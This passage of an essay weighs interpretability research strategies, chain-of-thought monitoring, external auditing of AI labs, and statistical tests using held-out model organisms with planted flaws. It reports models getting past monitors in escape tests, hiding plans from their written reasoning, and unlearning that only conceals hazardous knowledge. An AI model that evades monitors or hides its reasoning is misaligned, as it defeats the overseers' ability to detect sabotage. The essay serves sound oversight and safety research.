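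The same mistake could matter a great deal for models with public weights. A developer might train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, see its score fall on a test such as WMDP-cyber, which measures knowledge useful for cyberattacks, and release it. But Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide such knowledge, not remove it. Someone with the weights could recover it far more easily than teach it to the model again. The test score alone would therefore lead the developer to release the model by mistake, and knowing whether the knowledge was removed or only hidden would change that decision.

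Learning that the old fact is still stored makes it much easier to think of a harder test. A pragmatist could reply that the Obama question is itself a black-box test, and that the developer needed harder tests rather than a theory of the model. That is partly right, but someone still has to think of those tests.

### Automated research and the talks with Goodfire

Long-term understanding would be more worth pursuing if it took less human work. Cammarata thinks it soon will, because AI agents can run large-scale experiments on neurons. He says this already works for most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Tigges and colleagues have used agents for such experiments, but only to describe neurons one at a time.

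Agents speed up short-term research as well. Google's automated system was able to try thousands of probe designs because each one got a score within minutes or hours. Understanding has no comparable score, and agents that optimise a poor substitute could repeat, much faster, what happened when the field optimised reconstruction error. Anyone funding automated neuron research should therefore put some of the money into measuring understanding, for instance by testing how well people can predict a model's behaviour in new situations from the descriptions alone.

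OpenAI has considered a very large bet of this kind. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes several conversations in the summer of 2026 between Goodfire and OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman. At the time, OpenAI's staff were struggling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The price is good evidence that OpenAI badly wanted explanations, but little evidence that neurons can supply them, because a buyer would also get Goodfire's staff, software and customers.

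### The sceptical case

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, thinks the attempt to reverse-engineer models was over-funded from the start. On this view, large models are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, and there may be no explanation of one that is both short enough for a person to grasp and accurate enough to rely on. If there isn't, improving a particular method, such as dictionary learning, wouldn't solve the problem.

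The sceptics have a reasonable case based on staffing. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of research programmes, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. These are rough guesses that predate Anthropic's announcement, but they suggest that at the end of 2025 about three people were trying to reverse-engineer models for every one applying simple tools to a safety problem. Some of the people working on reverse engineering could have been improving black-box audits, which did better than white-box tools in the largest comparison so far.

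Nanda agrees with much of this. In the interview, he said the field was probably too popular relative to other alignment research. In his summary, Wiblin describes Nanda's most ambitious early hopes as probably dead. Nanda used to see a low chance of an enormous benefit from interpretability and now sees a high chance of a moderate one. He expects it to provide one of several layers of protection, each catching some of what the others miss.

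People who accept the same evidence can still disagree about what to fund, because a small change in one estimate can reverse the conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full understanding would be worth 100 and has a 2% chance of arriving in time, while simpler tools are worth 5 and have a 60% chance. The expected values are 2 and 3, so the simpler tools are the better choice. If the chance of full understanding is 5%, its expected value rises to 5 and it becomes the better choice. Nobody can tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance here, which is a reason to fund some of both. Another reason is that the first few researchers on either approach will probably achieve more than the hundredth.

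The unlearning results are the best defence of interpretability against Hendrycks, because they came from studying what individual neurons do. Defenders usually cite tools that people use, such as the probes in Gemini and Claude, but probing is older than the boom in reverse engineering and might have reached products without it. Where the next researcher should work depends little on whether the money was well spent in 2022, and the main alternative to white-box methods has become weaker since then.

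### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

That alternative is to read what a model writes before it answers. This text has never been a perfect record of how the model reaches its answer. Nanda mentions an experiment in which researchers asked models whether magnesium or aluminium had the larger atomic number, then asked again with the order reversed. The models sometimes gave inconsistent answers and justified each with selected facts, without mentioning that the order had influenced them.

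Nanda thinks a monitor doesn't need a complete account of the model's thinking, as long as the model can't carry out a complicated harmful plan, such as sabotaging code, without writing some of it down. For hard tasks, this used to be a fairly safe assumption, because models could not do enough of the work in their activations alone.

The assumption is getting weaker. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that the most advanced models can solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. In another test, where the institute told models to break out of weakly protected simulated environments, newer models more often got past a monitor that could see their actions but not their reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the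 model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

If that holds, developers can slow the decline but probably can't stop it. They can avoid rewarding a model for reasoning that looks harmless, since this might teach it to hide its plans. But a model that gets better at working things out internally has less need to write out its reasoning, whatever its later training rewards.

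The decline also means that a team following DeepMind's rule of starting with the simplest method will look inside models more often. Reading the reasoning is the simplest method on DeepMind's list, and it solved the shutdown case completely. If the model had written nothing useful, the same team would have had to rely on editing prompts and then, if that failed, on activations.

White-box monitors are not yet reliable enough to use alone, even if the need for them is greater. The UK institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, and Google's best practical probe missed a quarter or more of some kinds of attack. For now, white-box monitors are best used alongside monitors that read the text, as in Anthropic's misuse safeguards.

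Models still write down many of their plans, so laboratories can also use that writing to label data for white-box tools. This opportunity may not last, because each new generation may write down fewer plans. A team could collect cases in which a model's reasoning reveals an intention to cheat, remove the revealing passages, and test whether a probe detects the intention from activations elsewhere in the response. A good result would not guarantee success on models that keep their plans internal, since they may represent those plans differently. But a tool that fails this test is unlikely to do better when the model writes nothing.

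### Points on which the courses really differ

The two laboratories' approaches are closer in practice than their announcements suggest. Both want results that safety teams can use soon, and both have kept some exploratory research. Even Cammarata and Hendrycks could agree that a monitor for known misuse should start with a probe. They disagree on a few questions that evidence could help answer.

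| Disagreement | Evidence for short, task-driven projects | Evidence for long-term research |
|---|---|---|
| Are task scores a good guide? | Tools with high scores also find flaws that nobody planted | Tools with high scores keep missing such flaws, and knowledge of the mechanism explains why |
| Can anyone explain a large model? | Descriptions of neurons stop being useful when many neurons act together | People can predict behaviour in new situations from the descriptions |
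| Will understanding arrive in time? | Developers hand over risky work to AI while explanations still cover only fragments | AI agents make research on neurons much faster, or developers slow down |

The first question is the easiest to answer, since it requires only a good supply of natural flaws with confirmed causes. Every well-documented incident adds to that supply, so Anthropic's investigations could be useful to all sides if the company shares enough detail for others to test their own tools on the same cases.

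Until these questions are answered, a laboratory can spend most of its interpretability budget on work that will be useful whatever the answers are, such as labelled data, tests, and software for recording activations. These also remain useful after most changes of method. It makes sense to let a smaller group skip proxy tasks and pursue understanding for longer, as long as it still compares its methods with simple baselines.

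### What outside auditors can see

Auditors can't use a white-box method unless the laboratory gives them access to the model's internals. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, in which outside teams apply their own methods. The tests of GPT-5 included deception, attempts to subvert oversight, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory experiments. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes a similar assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, which compared the model with pre-release versions and looked for strategic deception and sabotage.

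METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, got deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. The list of what they provided did not include activations. If written reasoning becomes less informative, this kind of access will lose value even if its terms stay the same.

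The companies also approved which private information METR could publish, so readers can't tell what the companies held back. But METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a new model had come out. That suits a field where models and methods change quickly, because the assessors can ask each time whether a company's current monitoring still works.

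In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. The arrangement includes a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, which could remove the risk of leaks, the main practical objection to sharing activations. Goodfire specialises in models' internals, so its inclusion suggests that OpenAI expects at least some white-box work.

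OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, and Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, has invested in it. An assessor that hopes to be bought by the company it is assessing has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI's protocols cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, but for Goodfire they would need to cover acquisition talks as well as ordinary contracts. A second assessor without such ties should check any finding that depends on Goodfire's own methods.

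Judging from the auditing games, auditors should probably ask for access to the training data first. It made the biggest difference in the game with the hidden motive, although that flaw came from planted documents and a natural one might leave no such evidence in the data. Auditors should then ask for the black-box permissions that the best tools in *AuditBench* relied on, such as text completion and prefilling. Ordinary chat products often lack these, but a laboratory can grant them without revealing anything about the model's internals.

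Activations and gradients come next, because an auditor with both can fit probes and a J-lens in hours. An NLA takes far more compute, so an outside auditor will normally depend on the laboratory to supply one. The auditor then has to trust a tool built by the organisation it is auditing, unless there is an independent way to test it.

### Requiring a method, a result or access

A rule or safety framework that requires laboratories to use a particular method is easy to check, but it becomes outdated as methods improve. If a regulator had required laboratories to examine their models with SAEs in the summer of 2024, they would still be training SAEs for every new model, even for tasks that a simple probe does better. They would also have met the requirement however little they learned from them.

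Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal that specified the result but not the method. In February 2026, the company committed to developing an internal way of finding jailbreaks that get past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic expected the method to involve a lot of automation. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early.

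The same form would suit interpretability, since it sets a strong baseline and leaves engineers free to change methods. Its weakness is that Anthropic chose the baseline, ran the comparison and judged the outcome. An outside auditor should at least judge the outcome.

Required results are harder to specify for the flaws that worry people most, because nobody has a supply of real models that are secretly deceptive. A rule can still require access to things such as activations, training data and earlier versions of the model. Access requirements also last longer than methods, since nearly every white-box method of the past decade has started from activations or gradients. A sensible rule would guarantee auditors access and ask laboratories to show that their own tools work on a test the laboratories have not seen.

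### Tests on models that the builders have not seen

Such a test could use held-out model organisms. An independent body would train some copies of a model with hidden flaws and others with harmless changes, and keep the details secret. A laboratory would then run its auditing tool on all of them and report which ones it considered flawed. The testers would repeat the audit with the tool's white-box part switched off to see whether that part improves the results.

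The number of models matters more than it might seem. If a tool detects a fraction *r* of flawed models, and the models are independent, then

*chance of catching all n flawed models = rⁿ*

Anthropic's test of January 2026 caught all three models trained to sabotage the company. A process that catches only 37% of such models would still catch all three 5% of the time, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. To rule out a detection rate of 90% or less with 95% confidence, a tool would have to catch 29 flawed models without a miss. It would also have to pass 59 clean models without flagging any to rule out a false alarm rate of 5% or more at the same confidence level.

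Models with the same flaw are not independent test cases. The benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, and a tool that detects one version of a behaviour will often detect the others. If the models are counted as 14 independent cases, a perfect score would support a detection rate of only about 81%.

Even when a tool performs well, its results need careful interpretation. Suppose it catches 90% of flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that one real model in 100 has the flaw. Of 10,000 models, it would flag 90 of the 100 flawed ones and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 15% of the flagged models would have the flaw. A flag would justify a closer investigation, but not much more.

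Because planted flaws differ from natural ones, a pass is weak evidence that a tool would catch a model that is really scheming. A failure is more informative, especially on flaws that the tool's builders say it can detect. Testers can also plant each flaw in several ways and report the results separately, since an average could obscure the fact that a tool works only on models trained with synthetic documents.

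Engineers fit white-box tools to one model, so a good score on an open model such as Llama is weak evidence of how the same method would work on Claude or GPT. Testers therefore need to fine-tune the laboratory's own model, which means working inside the laboratory, perhaps in a secure environment like the one OpenAI has set up for its embedded assessors. They also need fresh test models for each major release, partly because engineers have to refit the tools and partly because builders learn from every result they see. Training dozens of variants of a frontier model is expensive, but testers can use light fine-tuning for most and save the costlier methods for a few.
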